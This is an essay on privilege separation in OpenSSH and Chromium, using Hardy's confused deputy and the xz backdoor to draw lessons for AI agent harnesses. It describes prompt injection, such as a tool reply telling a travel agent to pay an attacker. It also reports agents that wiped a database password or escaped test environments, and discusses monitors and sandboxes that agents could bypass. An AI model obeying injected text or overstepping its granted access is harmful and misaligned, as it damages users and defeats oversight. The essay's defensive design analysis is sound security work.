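# Lessons from Retrofitting Privilege Separation for the Design of AI Agent Harnesses

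## Privilege separation and the agent harness

Privilege separation divides software into a part that is exposed to hostile input and holds few rights, and a small trusted part that performs the sensitive operations. A login server, for example, has to read bytes from anyone on the internet and use the machine's secret key, but separate processes can do these two jobs. Engineers often make the split only after building or deploying the software, as they did with OpenSSH (a free program for remote login), the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Windows, and GitHub Actions (GitHub's service for running automated jobs on a code repository). In 2025 and 2026, developers began to divide AI agents in a similar way. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and changes things with little supervision.

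A *privilege* is a right to perform an operation that only some programs may perform, such as reading a private key or pushing code to a repository. The principle of *least privilege* holds that each component should have only the rights its current job requires. In the classic statement of the principle, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents or errors, which can happen without an attacker. They also pointed out that if few programs hold a right, an auditor has few programs to examine when someone misuses it.

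Least privilege still leaves a gap, because some programs need dangerous rights to do their job, and an attacker can gain those rights through a bug anywhere in such a program. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) addressed this in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* by splitting the program in two.

### Worker, interface and monitor

The *worker* (the 2003 paper calls it the "slave") handles the untrusted input and has few rights. The *monitor* is the small privileged part. Between them runs a narrow interface:

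```
untrusted input --> WORKER --request--> MONITOR --> keys, files,
                  (few rights) <--result-- (checks, acts)   accounts
```

When the worker needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks whether the request is currently permitted and, if so, carries it out and returns the result. The set of permitted requests can change during a session, so the monitor may refuse a request before login that it would allow afterward.

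Provos and colleagues use OpenSSH as their worked example. A monitor process keeps the rights of the superuser (the all-powerful Unix account), and an unprivileged worker process communicates with the network. Security depends largely on which requests the monitor accepts from the worker. In their example of a private signing key, the worker may ask for a signature, but no request returns the key. An attacker who takes over the worker can still misuse the requests that the monitor accepts, but can't obtain the key.

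Saltzer and Schroeder describe a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. This picture fits privilege separation well. On Unix, the operating system supplies the wall, since one process can't reach into the memory of an unrelated one, and the monitor is the guard. Several of their other principles apply to the guard's design. It must check every access, including accesses during startup and recovery ("complete mediation"), and it should deny access by default. It should also be small, because a mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, and somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line.

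Privilege separation determines which part of a program can perform an operation. Its name is easily confused with "separation of privilege," one of the 1975 principles, which requires more than one party to agree to an operation, as when a bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys to open.

A *sandbox* is an environment where code can use only the files, network connections and system calls that an operating system, virtual machine or runtime outside it allows. A worker often runs inside one. But a service's permitted operations may depend on earlier events, such as whether a user has logged in. A sandbox alone has trouble with such a service because it has no record of those events, so a monitor can keep track of them instead.

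### The confused deputy

A program can do damage with its rights even if it never gives those rights to its users and has no faulty line of code. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they had given it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the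 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler can't refuse to write output files to other directories, because users have good reasons to want them there. It can't refuse to write to SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access. A special check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler a new right.

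His diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence on its home directory, and had no means of stating which one it was using for which write. A *confused deputy* is a component with rights that someone induces to use them for a party that lacks them. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, and soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file in place of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket to hand over. (Hardy's employer sold an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a stake in the remedy. The diagnosis holds up without it.)

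Every monitor is a deputy by design, because it holds rights and exercises them at the request of a worker that has none. Checking that a request is well formed doesn't show whose purpose it serves. Suppose a monitor never leaks the credential for a code repository but pushes any commit the worker submits. An attacker who controls the worker can then push any commit without ever seeing the credential.

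### What a harness contains

An *agent harness* is the software around a language model that runs its loop, supplies tools, holds credentials and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), the word comes from the tack that ties a horse to a cart and reached AI through the software engineering term "test harness". De Macedo's definition has four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model reads, and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

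The *agent loop* is the cycle in which the model reads its context, proposes an action and receives the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs only text, which is either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer.

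The number of tools varies widely between harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of roughly 100 lines, gives its model a single tool, the command shell, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code. Many harnesses also accept outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to services such as databases or Slack.

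Tools need credentials, which are the keys and tokens that let a program into a cloud account or a code repository. These are often stored in environment variables, which the commands an agent runs normally inherit. Gemini CLI, Google's coding harness, therefore removes variables whose names contain words like TOKEN or SECRET before each command. A *credential broker* goes further by using a secret on the worker's behalf, so that the worker never holds it. The signature request of 2003 worked the same way.

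Permission checks decide which tool calls run. In Claude Code, a rule can deny a call, allow it or ask the user for approval, depending on the tool and the pattern of its arguments. Deny rules are checked first. Asking the user brings in a second party, so it resembles the two-key lock described in 1975 more than a program split into privileged and unprivileged parts. This check depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt, so it is weakened by *approval fatigue*, the decline in the user's attention as prompts accumulate.

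The harness also records each session in a log or transcript and uses memory to carry notes into later ones. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index whenever a session starts. Memory is useful, but a hostile instruction that gets into the notes can outlast the session in which it arrived. Partly for this reason, *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling each task with a temporary agent and discarding it afterwards.

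### Why a coding agent starts with its user's rights

The harness resembles a monitor in that nothing happens until it acts on the model's text, but in the simplest set-up no privilege boundary separates it from the commands it launches. A developer starts the harness from a terminal, and the operating system runs both under the developer's account. In 1988, Hardy described how whoever runs a program lends it their authority. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a coding agent's model chooses to run a test suite, the harness checks its policy and routes the call, and the operating system runs the tests with "ordinary permissions".

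Agents run under the developer's account because the builds, tests and version-control commands that make them useful already work there. Unix also offers few intermediate levels of privilege; Provos and colleagues complained that its kernel distinguishes mainly between the superuser and everyone else. As a result, command-line tools run "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user", in the words of NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. For many developers, those permissions cover every repository on the machine and any cloud credentials stored there.

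A permission check doesn't reduce an agent's access rights. In Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, a second model can approve calls that it classifies as safe, but Mistral warns in the documentation that an approved call still runs with all the access of the user's account.

Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex and Gemini CLI have operating-system sandboxing built in, Claude Code offers it as an option, and Hermes, OpenCode and Pi lack it. The coding editor Cursor runs terminal commands in a restricted environment by default. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the default preset for Codex in Microsoft's editor VS Code lets the agent work inside the project folder but requires approval to use the internet or anything outside the folder. The internet restriction is a simple case of *egress control*, meaning rules on what network traffic may leave, enforced somewhere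 the sandboxed program can't reach.

Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to provide their own protection. Pi's developers decline to build a partial sandbox because they think users would mistake it for a security boundary. That worry seems fair, but their decision leaves users to find a boundary elsewhere.

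### A worker that ordinary text can steer

*Prompt injection* is text in material the model reads that gets the model to follow someone else's instructions. It is possible because the harness appends files and web pages to the same prompt that carries the user's request, and the model has to work out from the wording which parts are instructions. Codex labels the items in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but the labels can't stop the model from following injected text. NVIDIA lists places where an attacker can plant such text for a coding agent: repositories, pull requests (proposed code changes), the history of past changes, and the instruction files that agents load automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which an AI travel agent queries a flight-search tool and a note in the tool's reply tells it to authorise a $500 payment to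 the attacker. They compare the problem to older injection attacks, which also exploited systems that mixed code with data. Separating the two is harder in a language model because text drives its planning.

The main difference from the older software is that an attacker can influence a model without exploiting a bug. Provos and colleagues were guarding against programming errors. Their worker did what its programmers had written until an attacker exploited a bug to take it over, and patching the bug stopped that attack. In an agent harness, the loop can run exactly as its designers intended and still pass an attacker's words to the model, which proposes the next command.

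An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who gave a coding agent access to production systems on Google Cloud, where it wiped a database password and locked the network. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases by escaping from a test environment to the open internet. Those agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the reports are weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are enough to rule out a design that trusts the worker whenever no attacker is present. These cases fall under what Saltzer and Schroeder called "accident or error".

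Privilege separation suits agents in one respect, because its monitor never relied on the worker behaving well. Keeping the interface narrow is harder. OpenSSH's monitor can work from a short table of permitted requests, while a shell tool accepts any command a programmer could type. Rules can narrow the interface somewhat. For example, Codex's policy language can allow `git status`, which only reports on a repository, without also allowing `git push`, which changes a remote one. But a coding agent often has to push, and the same command can push good code or sabotaged code. A monitor that checks only the command can't tell the difference, so like Hardy's compiler it may use its authority to carry out a harmful request. Some designers therefore use separate models for reading untrusted text and for choosing actions.

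NVIDIA argues that the monitor should sit beneath the harness, in the runtime that holds identities and credentials, because developers and plugins can modify a harness and a check that the agent can skip doesn't constrain it. NVIDIA develops such a runtime, OpenShell, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the argument is hard to fault when the agent's own shell can reach the harness's settings files. As a precaution, Codex makes its `.codex` settings folder read-only even inside a directory where the agent may otherwise write. NVIDIA concedes that moving the check into the runtime doesn't make the policy right.

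### Three questions for every case

Systems as unlike as a login server and a coding agent become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

An account of where the designers divided the system identifies the worker, the monitor and the requests that pass between them, and states which rights the worker kept. Those rights are easy to overlook, but a worker that can still access the user's files and an open network connection can do plenty of harm without sending the monitor any requests.

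Privilege separation takes processor time and memory, which are the easiest overheads to measure. The engineering work can be a larger burden. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that native sandboxing in a coding harness takes many thousands of lines of code. Privilege separation can also burden users, which Saltzer and Schroeder took seriously enough to make "psychological acceptability" one of their eight principles. People switch off protection that gets in their way.

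An attacker may get past privilege separation by breaking the monitor or the isolation boundary, misusing rights that the worker legitimately kept, or sending a permitted request for a bad purpose. A patch can fix a broken boundary, but the other two problems usually require dividing privileges differently. Evidence of these failures comes mostly from published vulnerabilities and real attacks for older systems, and often from staged tests for agents. These tests report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked test tasks in which the attacker's goal is carried out. A low rate means that most of the tested attacks failed, but it is weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has studied it.

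## OpenSSH: moving root privileges into a small monitor process

Until 2002, the OpenSSH server, a program called sshd, ran entirely as root, the superuser account. A main process waited for connections and forked a copy of itself to serve each one. The copy had to stay root throughout the connection because it might need at any moment to open a terminal for the user or sign something with the server's secret key. Provos and colleagues point out that such operations are a small part of what a server does. But the same process also parsed every packet a stranger sent, so a parsing bug could give the stranger control of the machine.

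### How the split works

In the split version, the copy forks again. The parent stays root and becomes the monitor. The child becomes the worker and gives up its root privileges before it accepts any data from the connection. It first makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so it can't open or create any files. Then it switches to a user ID and group ID that nothing else on the machine uses. Unix lets processes under the same user ID signal and debug each other, so a hijacked worker running under an existing account could have attacked that account's other processes. Workers for different connections also can't interfere with each other, because the system lets only root debug a process that has given up root privileges.

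The worker keeps a two-way channel to the monitor, which the monitor opened before the fork. Every request on the channel starts with its length and a number for its type. The monitor looks the number up in a table of the requests permitted at each stage of the login:

| Stage | What the worker may request |
|---|---|
| Key exchange | Parameters for the exchange, once; a signature with the server's key, once |
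| Key exchange finished | A check of the user name, once |
| User name checked | A check of a password, or of a public key and a signature made with it |
| Logged in | Parameters and signatures for renewing the session's keys; opening or closing a terminal |

If the worker sends a request that the current stage doesn't permit, the monitor terminates. The monitor also keeps its own record of the user name it has checked, and in challenge-response logins it compares the response with the challenge it issued. Only the monitor decides whether a login has succeeded, so an attacker who controls the worker can submit password guesses but can't declare one correct.

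The table can be this strict because a login follows a fixed order. A coding agent may read, edit and run things in any order, so a harness would have to tie its stages to some other event, such as when the agent first reads text from outside.

### Requesting the operation instead of the secret

Most of the requests are for information, such as whether a password is right. The monitor reads the password database and returns yes or no.

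The signature request works the same way. The server's secret key lets clients verify that they have reached the right machine. At the start of a connection, the worker exchanges a series of values with the client and sends a hash (a short digest) of them to the monitor, which signs the hash with the key and returns the signature. An attacker who stole the key could impersonate the server from another machine until the administrator replaced the key, even if sshd had been patched. But the monitor gives out only one signature before login, and that signature covers a single hash, so an attacker who loses control of the worker can no longer use the key.

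When the worker needs a terminal, it can't open one itself because the device belongs to root. The monitor opens the terminal, makes the user its owner and passes the open file to the worker through the channel, using a Unix facility called file descriptor passing. Provos and colleagues call this a capability request. As with the tickets Hardy wanted for the compiler, the worker can use one object but gets no general right to open devices.

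Even when the replies omit the key, a forked process can still receive fragments of it, because the process starts with a copy of its parent's memory. The release notes for OpenSSH 7.4 describe a theoretical leak of this kind, which nobody had observed with keys of normal size (OpenSSH, 2016). The maintainers have also continued to restrict signature requests. When a client asks the server to prove that it holds its various keys, release 10.5 allows at most one signature per key (OpenSSH, 2026).

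### Carrying a session across the login

After a successful login, the worker should run under the user's account. Unix has no portable way for a non-root process like the worker to change its user ID, so the worker exits and the monitor forks a new one that takes on the user's identity. Provos and colleagues call this a change of identity request and rate it the hardest kind of request to implement.

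Replacing the worker is difficult because the old worker's data disappears with it. The session can't continue without its encryption keys, packet counters, buffered data and compression state. The old worker packs most of this data into a message for the monitor, and the new worker unpacks it. Since the monitor never unpacks the message, corrupted data in it can harm only the new worker, which runs with the user's rights.

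The compression state had to survive the worker's exit. The zlib library compresses a stream by referring back to data it has already sent, and the client depends on the same history, so the server can't start afresh. Zlib's internal structures hold this history and contain many pointers to particular memory addresses. Zlib lets a program supply its own memory functions, so the developers wrote a set that placed these structures in memory shared by the worker and the monitor, where their addresses stayed valid after the worker had exited.

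They considered avoiding the export by keeping the first worker alive after login to encrypt and decrypt traffic, while a second worker ran the user's commands. They rejected this design because it needs another process for every login, copies data more often and adds little security.

In 2016, OpenSSH disclosed that some compilers could optimise away the bounds checks in the code that managed the shared memory, which might have let a hijacked worker attack the monitor. Pre-login compression had been off by default for more than ten years, but the memory manager was reachable even with it disabled. The maintainers removed pre-login compression from the server.

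A harness that restarts an agent with different rights makes a similar transfer when it passes the transcript to the new agent. The transcript may contain injected instructions, and the new agent has to read it to be of any use.

### Rights that stayed with the worker

Before login the worker has no access to files, but in the original split it could still open network connections. An attacker could use those connections to attack other services that trust the machine's address. The worker could also gather system information, such as which processes were running. Provos and colleagues suggested an external sandbox to restrict both.

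OpenSSH added a sandbox about ten years after privilege separation. According to OpenSSH, when the maintainers made privilege separation mandatory in release 7.5, it had been on by default for almost 15 years and the sandbox for almost five. The sandbox depends on what each operating system offers. Until July 2026, a Linux server whose sandbox failed to start would log the error and keep running. Such a failure now stops the server, according to the notes for release 10.4 (OpenSSH, 2026). Three months later, release 10.6 lost its sandbox on new versions of macOS because the interface the sandbox relied on no longer exists.

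After login, the worker has all the rights of the user's account, including access to the user's files. This is reasonable for a login server, because the person who logged in can run any command as that user anyway. The paper notes an exception for accounts that an administrator has restricted to certain commands. If a coding agent ran under a developer's account, the same kind of split would protect root and the other accounts on the machine, but not the developer's own repositories and tokens.

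A few old platforms never got even that much protection. According to the 2003 paper, the split would have to end at login on systems without file descriptor passing. As a result, on QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5, the process that served a logged-in user was still root, so it could make connections and claim network ports that the user had no right to. OpenSSH (2026) reported this in the October 2026 notes for release 10.6. The maintainers disabled two forwarding options on both platforms and plan to drop the platforms unless somebody finds an alternative.

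### What the split cost

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, or 2%. Many of the changes only wrapped an existing function call so that the monitor would carry it out. The monitor and the code for packing data added about 3,000 lines. The developers say the work left the rest of the program better organised and easier to audit, because each part needed a clean interface before they could move it into another process. They were judging their own work, but the explanation is plausible.

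The paper reports speed tests on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop. Without compression, a login took 0.767 seconds in the original version and 0.774 seconds in the privilege-separated version. Transferring a 10 MB file took 1.989 seconds in the original and 1.994 seconds in the separated version. Both differences are smaller than the variation the paper gives for its measurements, and the tests with compression gave similar results. The overhead is low because the monitor handles only short requests, while the worker encrypts and sends the file data. A design that passed every byte through the monitor would presumably be slower.

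Users had almost nothing to learn and no prompts to answer. Privilege separation made more work for the developers, who for years also supported a mode without it. That mode introduced a bug in which the server created certain forwarded sockets as root instead of as the user. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the bug in 2016, shortly before the maintainers made privilege separation mandatory.

### Would two thirds of future bugs be contained?

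The paper also estimates how much the split would help, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Of about 26,000 lines of code, including parts of the OpenSSL and zlib libraries, 67.7% run without privileges. If programming errors are spread "fairly uniformly", about two thirds of new ones won't give an attacker extra rights.

The assumption is doubtful, and it could make the protection look weaker or stronger than it is. The worker contains the code that handles packets and decompresses data, which attackers can reach much more easily than some other code. That would make the true share of contained attacks higher than two thirds. But a bug in the privileged third can give an attacker control of the whole machine. An audit of the monitor alone would miss most of that third, because only 900 of the 8,391 privileged lines belong to the monitor, while about half come from OpenSSL.

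Earlier bugs gave the authors a more direct test. They discuss five, each of which could have given an attacker root on the old server:

- An integer overflow in the code that was supposed to detect a known attack on SSH's checksums. It needed no login.
- A memory error in zlib, which also needed no login. An audit of OpenSSH's own source couldn't have found it.
- A fault in challenge-response authentication, again open to anyone on the network.
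- An off-by-one error in the code for channels, which carry several streams over one connection. The attacker had to log in first.
- A bug in passing on tickets for Kerberos, a network login system. This too required a login.

With the split, the first three bugs would have given the attacker control of a worker with no access to files and no special rights, and the last two would have given control of a process with rights the attacker already had. Five out of five is better than two thirds, but five known bugs are a small and convenient sample. The evidence is somewhat stronger because some of the bugs were unknown when the developers wrote the split.

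The later record is too thin to settle the matter. OpenSSH's own list of vulnerabilities has fourteen entries from 2021 to 2025, and eight of them concern only client-side programs, which the split doesn't cover. Of the six that affect the server, two might let an unauthenticated attacker run code. One, a memory error in release 9.1, was in the sandboxed worker, and the maintainers didn't believe anyone could exploit it. The other, a 2024 race condition, was in privileged code. The remaining four are a denial of service, a weakness in the SSH protocol and two mistakes in applying configured restrictions, none of which privilege separation was designed to stop.

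### Requests the monitor should have refused

An attacker who controls the worker will try the monitor's interface next, and the 2003 paper called for a careful audit of it. In November 2006 the maintainers fixed a weakness in the monitor that such an attacker could have used to fake a successful login. Two more faults became public in August 2015, when Jodeit (2015) requested official identifiers for them in *CVE request*. Both were in OpenSSH's support for PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules, a system that lets administrators add login methods), and neither affected OpenBSD, the operating system the project writes OpenSSH for first.

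In one of them, the monitor accepted an unnecessary user name from the worker, according to *CVE-2015-6563* in Canonical's Ubuntu vulnerability tracker. The monitor should have used the name it had already checked. An attacker who had hijacked the worker and also had a valid login could have impersonated another user.

The other fault was a use-after-free, in which the monitor kept using memory it had already released. Canonical's *CVE-2015-6564* (2015) explains that a worker could trigger it by sending a request unexpectedly early. The stages of the request table are meant to block out-of-order requests, but they did not block this one. Release 7.4 later enforced the order of login requests more strictly and made the monitor accept them only for login methods the administrator has enabled.

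Jodeit traced both faults to PAM code that OpenSSH took from FreeBSD in 2003, so they weren't in the original split. They were introduced soon afterwards with a feature that widened the interface, and remained for twelve years.

All these attacks required control of the worker first. The maintainers said in 2006 that they knew of no vulnerability that would give an attacker that control, so the faults weakened the second barrier but did not let an attacker in by themselves. An agent harness has a weaker first barrier, because prompt injection needs no bug in the worker. A monitor that accepts a name or path from the worker when it should look it up itself would therefore be exposed as soon as the harness is deployed.

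### Faults in code that ran as root

The most serious flaw in OpenSSH's own code since the split was in code that ran with full privileges and no sandbox, so an attacker didn't need to hijack a worker first. A client normally has two minutes to log in. When the time runs out, a timer interrupts whatever the server's privileged process is doing, and a short routine ends the connection and writes a log message. On Linux systems that use the common C library glibc, the logging function isn't safe to call in the middle of other work, because the program's memory may be half updated. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) showed that a remote attacker could exploit this race condition to run code as root.

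The attack took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average under laboratory conditions on 32-bit Linux, according to the release notes for OpenSSH 9.8 (OpenSSH, 2024). The maintainers believed an attack on 64-bit systems was possible, but nobody had demonstrated one.

Mark Dowd had reported the bug in 2006, and the developers had fixed it by keeping the unsafe call out of the timer routine. In October 2020, a revision of the logging code accidentally removed that safeguard. OpenBSD was not affected because it had introduced a safer logging function in 2001. Writing log messages does not seem to need root, but the privileged process did it, so a mistake in a change to the logging code was enough to expose the whole machine.

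A flaw that the maintainers patched in November 2026 shows a different limit of privilege separation. *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some accounts accepted passwords that should have failed. The flaw affected Linux systems that use the musl C library and don't use PAM, such as Alpine Linux. The official description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-123158* (2026), attributes it to confusion over whether a string was meant to be a password hash. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* place the root cause outside sshd. Separating the processes didn't prevent the bypass because the worker submitted a password at the right stage and the privileged side returned the wrong answer.

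The patch came out a day after the maintainers learned of the problem. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) quotes a statement by Damien Miller, one of OpenSSH's lead developers, who said they moved quickly because AI agents had recently rediscovered several bugs, sometimes within hours, so a long period of secrecy now mainly helps attackers. This makes containment more useful, since an attacker may find a bug before anyone has had time to install the patch.

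### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund noticed that logins on some Debian test systems had become slow, with refused logins taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), traced the delay to liblzma, a compression library from the xz project. Somebody had planted hidden code in xz releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 to attack sshd.

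OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. The library reached the server through other people's changes:

```
sshd --(patch by Linux distributions)--> libsystemd --> liblzma
```

Debian and several other distributions had patched sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that the patch linked sshd to the library libsystemd to use one notification function. Libsystemd in turn depended on liblzma, so both libraries loaded into sshd's memory when it started and ran with its privileges.

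The hidden code was therefore active as root before any worker existed. It redirected a function that sshd uses to check signatures during login. Solar Designer (2024) relayed a later finding that the code could also replace the functions the monitor uses to answer login requests, so an attacker could change the answers without having to get around the monitor's checks.

The zlib bug that Provos and colleagues discussed was also in a third-party compression library, but the split would have contained it because zlib handled network data inside the worker. Liblzma did no work for sshd, yet it ran in the privileged process. Firefox's developers later went further than OpenSSH and isolated individual libraries within a single program.

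Freund caught the hidden code early, and largely because it was slow. He found that it entered only builds for 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux made as Debian or RPM packages, and that the bad releases had mostly reached pre-release versions of distributions. The conclusion in *Wolves in the Repository* that the attacker could connect to any OpenSSH server is therefore too broad.

OpenSSH's developers then wrote their own code for the notification, so sshd no longer needs libsystemd for it. The systemd developers changed libsystemd to load many of its dependencies, including the compression libraries, only on demand.

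### Separate programs for separate jobs

Until 2024, the main process, the monitor and the worker all came from one program file. They ran with different privileges, but each carried code that it never used. In May of that year, Miller announced in *Splitting sshd* (2024) that the developers had begun to split the file up. They eventually aim to put all the privileged code in a completely separate program from the unprivileged code. The announcement doesn't mention the xz backdoor, which had become public seven weeks earlier.

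OpenSSH 9.8, released in July 2024, began splitting sshd into separate programs. sshd now only listens for connections, checks the configuration, loads the server's keys and limits how many logins can be in progress. For each connection it starts a second program, sshd-session, which handles the SSH protocol, the login and the user's commands. The maintainers said they made the split because the listener can be much smaller when it doesn't have to support the protocol. The same release removed the last support for running without privilege separation.

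In April 2025, release 10.0 moved the code for the login phase out of sshd-session into a third program, sshd-auth. According to OpenSSH (2025), the split gives the code that strangers can attack before logging in a memory space "entirely disjoint" from that of the code for the rest of the connection. It also saves a little memory, because the login code unloads after login. Users notice little beyond new names in process lists and logs, but Linux distributors have to package the extra programs.

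The maintainers have since reduced what the login code has to process. Release 10.5 checks whether the server allows a client's type of key before parsing the key, a change suggested by Christopher Paul Rohlf of Anthropic. The programs still have to pass session data to one another, as the workers did in 2002, and release 10.4 checks that data more strictly in case an attacker takes over sshd-auth or sshd-session.

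## Chromium: separating web pages from the user's files, then from each other

In 2008 most web browsers ran as a single process, usually with all the user's rights. A browser has to parse pages from anyone on the internet, so a bug in its image decoder could let a stranger read the user's tax records or install software. Chromium, the open-source basis for Google's Chrome, divided the work between processes. Barth, Jackson and Reis, who worked on it at Google, described the design in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008) and compared it to OpenSSH's.

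Google separated web pages from the user's files before it released Chrome. The separation between web sites reached users ten years later, and its developers had to add it to a browser that millions of people already used.

### The renderer and the browser process

Chromium's workers are its *renderers*. A renderer parses a page's HTML, runs its JavaScript, decodes its images and draws the result as a bitmap. Roughly speaking, each tab has its own renderer. The monitor is the *browser process* (called the "browser kernel" in the 2008 paper). It holds cookies, saved passwords and history, and handles the network, the screen and the disk.

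On Windows, the renderer runs with a security token that fails almost every access check, so it can't open the user's files. It has to request anything outside its own process from the browser process. Renderers may request any ordinary web address, but most may not request addresses that begin with `file:`, because those lead to the user's disk.

A webmail site has to be able to upload files as attachments, but a hijacked renderer that could upload any file could steal any file. The browser process therefore displays the file picker itself and treats the user's choice as permission for that renderer to upload that one file. Choosing a file both identifies it and authorises its use, as with Hardy's capabilities, so the user never sees a separate security prompt. An agent harness could likewise treat the user's dragging a file into the conversation as permission to read that file.

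The developers also kept most parsing out of the browser process. To show a site's icon, the browser process downloads the image, passes it to a renderer for decoding, and copies the resulting bitmap to the screen. Barth and colleagues still counted about 700,000 lines of code in the browser process, which served as the monitor, and about 1,000,000 in the renderer. OpenSSH's monitor had 900. Chromium's monitor was too large for the line-by-line audit that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

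Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. Flash used the webcam and updated itself on disk, so confining it risked breaking it. An attacker who exploited a bug in Flash could therefore avoid the sandbox.

### Which assets the first split protected

The 2008 design aimed to stop an attacker who controlled a renderer from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed into other programs, or reading the user's files. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, by contrast, stopped an attacker from overwriting files but not from reading them, as Jackson explained in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*.

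The design didn't protect web sites from each other. Browsers enforce a *same-origin policy*, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's data, but Chromium left that enforcement entirely to the renderer. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore obtain every site's cookies and every saved password. Barth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They accepted it because existing pages had to keep working, and research browsers with finer divisions had broken too many pages. The OP browser, for example, couldn't have run Gmail.

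"The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser" estimates the benefit by working out where the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008 would have occurred in Chromium. Of these, 87 would have been in the renderer. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have kept the attacker away from the user's files. Eleven would have been in the browser process, and the other five could not be classified.

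Eight of those eleven came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. A bigger sandbox wouldn't have stopped them, because some part of the browser has to make those calls. The sample is better than OpenSSH's five bugs, but the developers were again evaluating their own design, and they used bugs from other browsers, whose vendors report them in different ways.

A bug in Chromium itself gave a more direct test. Before the first public release, the developers learned that a web page could use an XML feature to load the contents of any URL into itself and read them, which the renderer should have prevented. When they tried the attack, the browser process blocked the renderer's requests for local files but allowed its requests for pages from other web sites.

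### Bernstein's objection

A year before the Chromium paper, *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) argued that this sort of work is largely a distraction, and called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". In ten years nobody had found a security hole in qmail, the mail server Bernstein wrote, although he had offered $500 for one.

His argument depends on a strict definition of *untrusted* code, which is code that can't violate the user's security requirements whatever it does. Removing a program's unneeded rights doesn't make its bugs less urgent to fix if it can still do serious harm with the rights it keeps.

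Bernstein's example is a helper program that the Netscape browser used to look up the network addresses of web sites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it couldn't read the disk. A bug discovered afterward in the lookup library allowed an attacker to take over the helper, falsify Netscape's later lookups and steal the user's web connections, all without access to the disk.

Bernstein made the same criticism of his own software, qmail. He had boasted in its documentation that an intruder who controlled several of its programs still couldn't take over the machine. But one of those programs sends the outgoing mail, so the intruder could steal or corrupt all of it, which is a disaster for a mail server. He concluded that qmail had been safe only because it had few bugs.

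The 2008 renderer fails this test. Bernstein had already described this case, writing that an operating system does nothing to stop one web page from stealing from another in the same browser. Each of the 38 bugs that Barth and colleagues counted as mitigated would still have exposed the user's bank and email accounts.

But code can be trusted for one requirement and untrusted for another. The first split was a large gain for the requirement that web pages can't read the user's files, because it made a million lines of renderer code untrusted in Bernstein's sense, provided the sandbox held. Bernstein also gives little weight to limiting damage, though most people would rather have an attacker steal a web login than take over the whole computer.

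The best reply comes later in the same paper, where Bernstein describes a program that converts a JPEG to a bitmap inside a sandbox. The program can only read the JPEG and write the bitmap. An attacker who takes it over with a malicious JPEG can produce any bitmap, but whoever made the JPEG could do that anyway. So he does favour sandboxes when the boundary matches the security requirement. The Netscape helper was harder to confine because it handled data from many sources, and each source had to be kept from altering the others' data.

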